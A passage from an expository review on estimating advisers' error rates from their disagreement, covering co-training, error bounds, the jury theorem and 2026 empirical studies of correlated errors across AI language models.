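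d = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

If we write yes as 1 and no as 0, d is also the mean squared gap between the answers.

Suppose the advisers have the same error rate e, below one half, and make their errors independently. Then b is e², so

d = 2e(1 − e), and therefore e = (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2.

Advisers who differ in 18% of cases are each wrong in 10%. An error rate of 90% also solves the equation, because reversing every answer from both advisers leaves d unchanged. We need e to be below one half to exclude that solution. With 400 independent cases, the standard error of this estimate of e is about one percentage point, so the record can be quite short.

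Without independence, we can only rearrange the first equation:

(e₁ + e₂)/2 = d/2 + b.

Two advisers' average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate d, so when d is 0.18, it is at least 9%. But agreement doesn't put an upper limit on the error rate, because the record of agreement looks the same whether both advisers are right or both are wrong. For example, two copies of one adviser always agree, however often they are wrong.

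Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of shared errors into the product of the two error rates and a term for the correlation ρ between the errors. With equal error rates, the same algebra gives d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ). A disagreement rate of 18% then implies very different error rates:

| Correlation between errors | Error rate of each adviser |
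|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

In the last row, the advisers do no better than a coin toss.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper about testing language models on particular applications, treats agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as strong evidence that a case needs checking. In one migration task, the first undetected wrong translation was found because a second model, tried only to save money, gave a different result. On open-ended tasks like this one, disagreement doesn't prove an error, since two different outputs may both be valid.

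Even a correct error rate is only an average. The two fault alarms from the earlier example differ in 17.8% of cases, and the formula gives an error rate of 9.9%, which is correct to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. When the alarms agree, they are wrong only 1.2% of the time, but nearly all of their agreements are cases where neither sounds. When both alarms sound, there is no fault in about half of the cases.

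### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, used agreement to train classifiers when labelled cases were scarce. Each case has two "views". For a web page, one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of the links that point to it. They make two assumptions:

- Either view alone is enough to determine the right answer.
- The views are independent given the right answer.

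Suppose a rule based on link text is slightly better than chance at spotting home pages for university courses. We can use its guesses as labels to train a second rule, based on page text. Many of these labels are wrong, but by the second assumption, the mistakes are unrelated to a page's text once we know the page's true category. They therefore act as random noise, which many learning methods can tolerate. Blum and Mitchell prove that any class of rules learnable from randomly mislabelled cases is also learnable from unlabelled cases and one such weak rule.

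The independence assumption is very strong. If it holds, any page text found on course pages can occur with any link text that points to course pages, so two rules that never disagree must give all course pages the same answer. The same goes for all other pages. This leaves only four possible pairs of rules: the correct pair, its exact reversal, always yes and always no. The weak rule only has to pick one of the four. Blum and Mitchell suggest that getting so much from unlabelled data is a reason to doubt the assumption.

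Their experiment used 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, of which 22% were course pages. They trained one classifier per view on 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about and added them to the shared training set. Over five random splits of the data, the error rate of the combined classifier averaged 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when it learned from the 12 pages alone. The page-text classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link-text classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

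If each view alone determines the answer, someone who has one view has nothing left to learn from the other, so the left side of the rectangle condition is always zero and the condition holds. If the views are instead independent given a yes/no answer, the condition is guaranteed under logarithmic loss but not under squared error. Views can be substitutes without satisfying either assumption. The two medical tests are substitutes, but neither determines the outcome, and they aren't independent given the outcome. Among successful treatments, the second test is good in 75% of cases overall but in only 67% of those with a good first test.

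### From disagreement to an error bound

Co-training showed that agreement could help, but it didn't give a limit on the error rate that someone could calculate from the record. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester provided such a limit in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001). They keep the assumption that the views are independent given the right answer, but drop the requirement that each view determine that answer. They also allow more than two possible answers and let the advisers abstain.

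Let u be the share of cases in which the first adviser contradicts the second when the second gives answer i. If u is below one half for every possible i, and there are enough unlabelled cases to ignore sampling error, the first adviser's error rate on cases whose right answer is i is at most

u/(1 − 2u).

To prove this, Dasgupta and colleagues first show that when the second adviser says i, the right answer is i with probability at least 1 − 2u. By independence, when the second adviser correctly says i, the first adviser errs at its usual rate for answer i. Each of these errors contradicts the second adviser, so the error rate times 1 − 2u can't exceed u.

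The bound holds even when the advisers' error rates differ, but it is looser than the exact formula. When yes and no are equally common, advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time disagree in 18% of cases, which gives a bound of 28%. If they disagree in 2% of cases, the bound is 2.1% and each is actually wrong about 1% of the time.

As with the exact formula, a decision-maker can't tell from the record whether two advisers are good or consistently swap the answers. The bound therefore holds only up to a relabelling of the answers, and finding the correct relabelling takes a few labelled cases. The bound doesn't apply to two advisers who always say yes, because neither ever says no.

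If the advisers' answers are independent given the right answer, anything they have in common must come from the right answer. The mutual information between their answers is therefore a lower limit on how much each reveals about the right answer. Under logarithmic loss, as shown earlier, it also equals the amount of value one answer loses for someone who already has the other, so the overlap that reveals the advisers' accuracy also makes them substitutes. In the example with 10% error rates, the answers share 0.32 bits, so one answer is worth 0.53 bits by itself but only 0.21 bits to someone who has the other.

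### When each view is nearly enough

Kakade and Foster (2007), in *Multi-View Regression via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, consider linear predictions of a numerical outcome. Instead of independence, they assume that the best predictor from either view has a mean squared error within ε of that of the best predictor from both views. These predictors may all be poor, as long as using both views is little better than using one.

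Under this assumption, the two views' best predictions must approximately agree. By the identity for squared errors, each has a mean squared distance of at most ε from the best joint prediction. The root-mean-square gap between them is therefore at most 2√ε, so their mean squared gap is at most 4ε.

If the best possible predictors are linear, the best joint prediction is the pooled estimate. The assumption then means that both parties' mean squared estimation errors are at most ε, which is the kind of conclusion Frongillo and colleagues reach. Kakade and Foster derive agreement from a small estimation error, while the agreement theorem derives a small estimation error from agreement and requires substitutes. A small ε also implies that the rectangle condition nearly holds, with an average shortfall of at most ε. The converse is false, because the medical tests satisfy the condition exactly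 but have an ε of 0.0625.

Unlabelled cases help by showing which parts of the two views vary together. Kakade and Foster's method gives less weight to anything in one view that is poorly correlated with the other, since their assumption implies that it can't matter much. Suppose a view has 1,000 inputs but the squares of its correlations with the other view sum to only 20. With 2,000 labelled cases, the part of the expected excess error due to limited data is then at most 0.01, compared with a limit of 0.5 without the reweighting. But if the assumption fails, the method can discard useful information. The two medical tests are uncorrelated, so the method would ignore both and predict a 50% chance of success for everyone.

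### Three or more advisers

A disagreement rate of 18% is consistent with two independent advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time, but also with one who is always right and one who is wrong 18% of the time. A third adviser resolves this. If a₁₂ is the rate at which the first two advisers give the same answer, and their errors are independent, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three advisers give three such equations, which are enough to find their three error rates. For example, if the first and second advisers agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, then their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30% respectively, provided all three do better than chance.

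Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), tested this formula and a version that allows dependent errors. In the second version, each group of advisers has its own rate of erring together, so there are always more unknowns than equations. The researchers therefore choose the solution that fits the observed agreement rates with the least dependence between errors.

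The first dataset came from a system that sorts noun phrases into 15 categories, such as rivers and beverages. Four classifiers used different clues, such as spelling or the verbs that occur with the phrase. The least-dependence method estimated their error rates to within 0.5 percentage points on average, and to within 0.8 points with only 50 unlabelled phrases per category. The formula for three independent classifiers was off by 2.8 points and sometimes gave impossible values. The system's designers had tried to make the classifiers err independently, but pairs erred together several times as often as independent classifiers would.

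In the second, harder dataset, eight classifiers used brain scans to guess which of two story passages a person was reading. The estimates of their accuracy were off by 4.4 points on average, and by 11 points when only four classifiers were used. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, later used a Bayesian model to estimate accuracy to within a few percent on two datasets.

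These are good results, but choosing the solution with the least dependence is still an assumption. Four copies of one classifier always agree, and in their case that solution is that none of them ever errs, so the method would estimate their error rate as zero even if they were wrong 40% of the time.

Logic can expose some shared errors without any assumption about dependence. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used constraints such as the rule that one thing can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Gorbett and colleagues apply a similar idea to pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true.

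Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The check proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other four pairs, in which at least one model rejects the true claim. In tests on open-weight language models, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers.

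### Unanimous panels

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) gives the strongest argument for asking many advisers. If they answer a yes/no question independently and each is right with the same probability p, above one half, the majority of a large enough panel is almost certain to be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) work out what a person consulting such a panel would see in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*.

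All K advisers are right with probability p^K and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^K. A unanimous panel is therefore right with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K).

Five advisers who are each right 70% of the time all agree in only 17% of cases, but when they do, they are right 98.6% of the time. If the panel splits, the same formula applies with K replaced by the majority's lead. The majority in an 8–6 vote among such advisers is right 84.5% of the time, the same as a unanimous panel of two.

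As a panel grows, it becomes nearly certain to split, which Sasahara and colleagues define as having at least two advisers on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the panel splits in 61%. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities. This happens at 14 advisers when each is right 70% of the time, and at six when each is right 60% of the time. So a split isn't a sign that the panel has failed, but constant unanimity from a large panel on difficult questions is suspicious.

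Correlated errors make unanimity much less reassuring. If 14 advisers err independently and each is right with probability p = 0.7, all of them are wrong about once in 20 million cases. In simulations where a shared factor linked their errors, all were wrong about once in 2,000 cases when the correlation in the underlying factor model was 0.2, and once in 66 when it was 0.5. The share of cases with a split also fell, from 95% with independent advisers to about 83% at a correlation of 0.2 and 63% at 0.5. An unusually low split rate can be a sign of shared error, but a mix of easy and hard questions can also cause one. If p is 0.89 for half the questions and 0.51 for the rest, independent advisers split in only 73% of cases, although p still averages 0.7.

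Asking one model the same question many times doesn't avoid the problem. The answers may be independent draws, but p is now the model's chance of answering that particular question correctly. If the model is wrong 90% of the time, the votes split the same way as if it were right 90% of the time, and a larger sample only makes a wrong majority more likely.

### Disagreement as a signal in language models

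In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether a second language model can help find a first model's errors. They used seven small open models from five families, each with at most eight billion parameters. After one model answered a question, they gave the question and answer to a second model and measured how low a probability it assigned to the answer's words. The second model didn't have to generate any text, so the check took little compute.

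Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the improbability signal averaged 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It did better in 12 of the pairs.

The next table compares it with two signals that take more computation, for pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five percentage points. One is whether the second model gives a different answer when asked directly. The other is how much the first model's answer varies over ten attempts.

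| Test | Improbability to second model | Different answer from second model | Variation over ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Comparing answers was the best signal on three of the four tests, by a wide margin in mathematics. The improbability signal's main advantage is that it needs less computation.

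Some of the benefit may come from the second model's greater accuracy, since the study never used a weaker model to check a stronger one. On MMLU, the size of the accuracy gap made little difference, and the best results came from models of similar size but different families. But on TriviaQA with a source text, a larger gap helped. For one pair whose accuracies differed by only one point, the improbability signal scored 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

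The signal rose sharply when only the first model was wrong, but not when the second model was wrong too. Gorbett and Jana attribute its failures to cases where both models have the same knowledge gaps. These scores also only rank answers by how suspicious they are, and don't give an upper limit on how many of the unsuspicious answers are wrong.

### Two kinds of bound

The bounds in this section measure error against the right answer, and they require a limit on how often the advisers err together. The agreement theorem of Frongillo and colleagues measures error against the pooled estimate. It allows shared errors but assumes that the advisers' signals are substitutes and that the advisers share a correct prior. Collina and colleagues assume neither a common prior nor independent errors, but the calibrated parties they study learn the outcome after every case, whereas nobody learns it in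 the setting here.

For example, suppose the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and an instrument gives the wrong answer in 10% of cases. The decision-maker and the adviser either read the same instrument or read separate ones that err independently.

| | Same instrument | Separate instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate between readings | 0 | 18% |
| Error rate according to the formula | 0 | 10% |
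| Actual error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Mean squared gap between estimates | 0 | 0.115 |
| Decision-maker's mean squared estimation error | 0 | 0.035 |

With the same instrument, the disagreement formula is badly wrong because its independence assumption fails, but the agreement theorem is right because the adviser adds no information and the estimation error is zero. With separate instruments, the formula gives the correct error rate, but the gap is far too large for the agreement theorem to guarantee anything.

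The decision-maker's average squared distance from the outcome is 0.09 in both columns. Learning the adviser's reading would reduce it by 0.035 if the two use separate instruments, but not at all if they use the same one. In that case, only a different source of information would help.

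## Shared errors among current AI models

Two people who rely on the same faulty measurement will always agree, and neither can correct the other. Suppose the level of a substance in patients' blood is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a variance of 100. A laboratory measures it with an error that is also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance, and is independent of the true level. The decision-maker and the adviser each receive only the laboratory's reading.

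If the reading is 120, on average half of the 20-point excess comes from the patient and half from the laboratory, so both parties estimate 110. Their signals are substitutes and their estimation error is zero, as with the shared instrument in the previous section. But the average squared distance between their estimate and the true level is 50, half of what it would be without the reading, and they can't reduce it by talking to each other.

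This doesn't undermine the agreement theorem as long as both parties know they have the same reading. Suppose instead that the decision-maker hears 120 from several sources and believes each used a different laboratory.

| Readings of 120 | Decision-maker's estimate | Average squared distance they expect | Actual average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 113.3 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
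| 10 | 118.2 | 9.1 | 83.5 |

The common-prior assumption now fails because the decision-maker is wrong about how the readings are related. With ten copies of the reading, the decision-maker does only slightly better than someone who ignores the laboratory, but feels far more certain. A record of outcomes would show the mistake, since patients estimated at 118 would average 110.

How far the errors of AI models overlap is an empirical question. To answer it, researchers compare the models' answers with known right answers.

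### The effective number of advisers

Suppose n advisers' errors all have variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of the advisers' average then has variance

v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With m independent advisers, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers, which is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally good:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

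In the laboratory example ρ is 1, so ten advisers count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

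The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number for the nine models was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

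Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are only departures from popular opinion, but ambiguity doesn't explain the result. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two AI responses. By a similar calculation, ten people labelling the sentence pairs counted as almost six.

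Averages matter more directly in rough numerical estimation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 such questions from 15 open-weight models, most of them small. With errors measured in powers of ten, two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.906 across questions, so 30 of them counted as only 1.1 independent answers. The correlation between answers from different models was 0.591, so 30 answers, each from a different model, would count as 1.65.

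Averaging 30 answers from one model cut its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, averaging would have cut the error by at least 74%. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error that a model's answers shared.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models in a team see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error that team members shared was essentially unchanged. The models' agreement was therefore almost no evidence of accuracy.

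The formula concerns averages, but correlated errors can also limit the benefit of majority voting. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) studied trading signals from language models, where three votes with an error correlation of 0.96 were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The paper reports that the three-vote majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single vote. With independent votes of the same quality, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time.

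### Correlated errors that are partly chance

Advisers' errors can be highly correlated even when the advisers don't share a mistake. In the two-test example, the parties have independent information and use it correctly. The average squared distance between each party's estimate and the outcome is 0.1875, of which 0.125 is due to chance that affects both equally. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds. For example, both parties look too optimistic when a promising treatment fails.

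In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. An error was the model's probability minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 models with independent errors. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the average slightly, to 0.78.

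Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. Chance must account for part of the correlation, but the combined forecast of the site's own users helps to limit how much. That forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so chance can't contribute more than 0.084. Spiro's figures imply that two models' errors have an average covariance of about 0.125. At least a third of that covariance therefore came from something that better forecasters avoided.

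Part of the shared error was a common bias. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The users may also have read news that none of the models had, and consulting a second model would not have supplied it.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of this difficulty, because each question has a fixed right answer that an expert could know. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In the main experiment, 53 students drew 50 answers per question from models in the 2025 GPT-4.1 family.

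GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, only 28% of its consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 was the more consistent of the two but not more accurate, so a model's consistency was a poor guide to whether it was right.

Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. The baseline in the last column comes from shuffling the models' wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any tendency to choose a particular letter but removes the answers' link to the questions' content.

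| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Share expected from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The difference is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet, but not for Opus. The samples are small, and Ding notes that the answer key may be wrong for a few questions. The models also tended to be confident in these errors, repeating the same wrong option in most of their attempts.

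GPT-4.1 and each Claude model chose the same option on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%). Ten of the answers GPT-4.1 shared with Haiku were wrong, as were ten of those it shared with Sonnet. So when GPT-4.1 agreed with either model, the shared answer was wrong in between 34% and 45% of cases.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on that country's law. The models ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to much older and weaker ones. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models had made independent errors at these accuracy levels, the majority would have been right about 98% of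 the time.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore no evidence of knowledge that better pooling could recover, although Manrique and colleagues take it as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answer.

Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models didn't have, or to a court ruling issued after their training. On others, the right choice was "both" or "none of the above", but the models tended to choose a more concrete option. Missing documents and recent rulings resemble the shared laboratory reading, because every adviser lacks the same fact.

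A shared process can have the same effect even if every model reads carefully. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines models that search company filings for debt covenants, the conditions that lenders attach to loans. Among filings where every model reported no threshold for such a condition, about 5% did state one. With a narrower definition of the condition, the share was about 1%. The models had not simply overlooked a clause in the text they were given in any of 16 sampled misses. Another careful model in the same process would not have caught those misses.

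### Questions that defeat every model

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the advisers on a panel are wrong together. If three advisers are each wrong in 10% of cases, and any two of them are both wrong in 2%, all three could be wrong together in anywhere from 0% to 2% of cases.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 (5.2%) of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The excess suggests that a few problems are hard for every model in a way that pairwise correlations don't capture.

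The best model solved only 83.6% of the problems, which is low for such models on this test, so some of the joint failures may come from how the models were run or graded. The estimate is also based on only seventeen events, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1% for the true rate.

The format of a question also affects whether models share errors. Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions, first with answer options and then without them. Removing the options raised the number of questions that every model got wrong from zero to ten. Part of the reason is that when dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will usually guess right.

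If all the models get a question wrong, no rule that picks one of their answers can get it right. But their wrong answers may differ, and the decision-maker may then notice a problem. Agreement conceals the error only when the models give the same wrong answer.

### Where agreement still predicts correctness

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) counted these matching failures for a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question once without seeing the others' work.

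| Test | Panel's most common answer right | Unanimous answers right | All four gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA, science | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On every test, an answer was more likely to be right when models agreed on it, and on GPQA agreement doubled that chance. In mathematics, answers the models agreed on were almost always right. A wrong calculation can produce almost any number, so two models that make different mistakes rarely get the same result. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and every model can choose the same one if it is plausible enough.

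The figures for science and general knowledge call for some caution. Liu's panel scored only 36.9% on GPQA, while Chen's best model scored about 85% on a subset of the same questions, so something about Liu's set-up may have depressed the scores. The panel also rarely agreed, so its unanimous GPQA answers cover only about 26 questions.

Liu also found that agreement between different models was more useful than one model's agreement with itself. Qwen3-235B generated 12 candidate solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, and its most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems. Choosing the candidate that the four-model panel favoured raised this to 56.7%, the highest score possible with those candidates. There were only 30 problems, but the panel also did better on the six other tests, usually by a smaller margin.

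Other tasks show the same pattern. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, and verdicts with any dissent were right 63.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong, but these judges were wrong in one of every 11 unanimous verdicts. *FORUM* (2026) tests whether models can locate an object in a picture from a phrase describing it. Answers given by only one of three models were right 31% of the time, compared with 60% for answers given by two models and 85% for answers given by all three. When a model kept repeating an answer that no other model supported, it was right only a third of the time.

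Agreement usually raises the probability that an answer is right. When models agree, that probability ranges from near-certainty in mathematics to about 70% on general knowledge. A decision-maker can't determine it from agreement alone and needs some cases with known answers from the same kind of task.

### Mixing model families

A decision-maker might hope to avoid shared errors by consulting models from different companies. This does lower the correlation, but often not by much.

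| Study and task | Error correlation within a family | Between families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *FORUM*, finding objects in pictures | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Colombian law, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Manrique and colleagues suggest that shared answers depend more on how capable the models are than on who made them.

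Lower correlation may also make little difference to the number of shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families.

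A more accurate second adviser can reduce shared errors more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first adviser's. By the earlier formula for shared errors, two advisers that each err in 20% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.36, err together in 0.2² + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each error rate to 15% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

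This is also why mixing models indiscriminately can reduce accuracy. Chen examined all 455 sets of three models from a pool of 15. On average, a set's majority vote was two percentage points less accurate than its best member on a mix of easier tests, and ten points less accurate on MMLU-Pro. When Chen instead mixed models of similar quality, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. Similarly, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that in numerical estimation, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of identical models, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

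Differences in how models produce their answers may be a better guide to shared errors than brand names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers, including GPT-5.6. They measured how well each pair's answers to 100 open-ended prompts compressed together, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Texts with similar patterns compress well together. Pairs with less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, although the relationship was modest.

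Panels of five models, chosen to be as varied as possible by this measure, gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate panels. Right answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. Choosing a varied panel therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten and required no labelled questions.

### The newest models

Evidence on models from the second half of 2026 is thinner. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) includes a test of whether models can find the step where each of 60 failed AI agent runs went wrong. GPT-6 Astra gave exactly the same answer as GPT-6.1 Sol in 47 runs, but matched the older GPT-5.5 in only 27 and the still older o3 in eight. Part of the difference arises because the older models often changed their answers when asked again. The comparison shows that closely related new models often agree, but it doesn't show how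 often their shared answer is right.

*What Counts as a Mistake?* (2026), a small study of Quranic recitation, compared new models with a reference. Six systems, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, marked errors in recordings according to a written guide. All six systems mislabelled a few of the same items, and Claude Fable 5.1 mislabelled those items too a day later. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's errors depended on the guide's distinction between a real mistake and a harmless difference in spelling. Models from three companies misapplied that distinction in the same way.

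*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right in 96% to 98% of attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and models from several providers failed some of the same tasks. Kelly and colleagues had selected tasks that at least one slightly earlier model failed, so the test concentrates on known weak points.

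High accuracy limits the damage from shared errors, but it also makes it more important to measure how much the advisers' errors overlap. Two advisers that are each right 97% of the time are both wrong in about one case in 1,100 if they err independently, but in one case in 33 if they fail on exactly the same cases.

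## Testing whether advisers' information overlaps

The decision-maker needs a record of outcomes as well as estimates, and preferably of the facts behind each estimate, because close agreement alone doesn't show whether the advisers' signals are substitutes or complements.

### What advice adds to existing decisions

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much value one party's signal could add to another party's decisions. They imagine someone who knows all the relevant probabilities and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The added value is this person's expected payoff when they see both the decisions and the signal, minus their expected payoff when they see only the decisions. The method assumes that the decisions reflect all the information used to make them.

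One of their examples is the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs 50, getting caught without it in the rain costs 100, and the other two combinations cost nothing. Taking it is therefore best when the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose the decision-maker has a record of 100 days:

| Decision-maker's choice | Adviser's forecast | Days | Rainy days | Best action | Total cost |
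|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | rain | 30 | 27 | take | 150 |
| take | dry | 20 | 8 | take | 600 |
| leave | rain | 20 | 8 | take | 600 |
| leave | dry | 30 | 3 | leave | 300 |

Someone who sees both columns has a total cost of 1,650, or 16.5 a day. Someone who sees only the decision-maker's choices can do no better than follow them, at a cost of 18.5 a day, so adding the adviser's forecasts saves 2 a day. Someone with no information would always take the umbrella, at a cost of 27 a day, and the same forecasts would save them 8.5 a day. The forecasts are worth less to someone who already has the decision-maker's choices, so the two are substitutes for this decision.

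The whole gain comes from the 20 days in the third row. If six of those days had been rainy instead of eight, leaving the umbrella at home would have been the best choice on those days, and the adviser would have added nothing. A hundred cases are therefore too few for a reliable answer.

Signals such as X-ray images never repeat exactly, so counting cases doesn't work for them. Guo and colleagues instead train one model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. They choose the best action according to each model's predictions and compare the average payoffs. If the second model misses a pattern in the signal, the method understates the signal's value.

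### Experiments with people and AI

To test the measure, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa. Each person priced 12 houses from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, so that people could make little use of them.

One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price. But when combined optimally with people's own guesses, the first AI's predictions could reduce the error by 4.6 percentage points and the second's by only 2.0.

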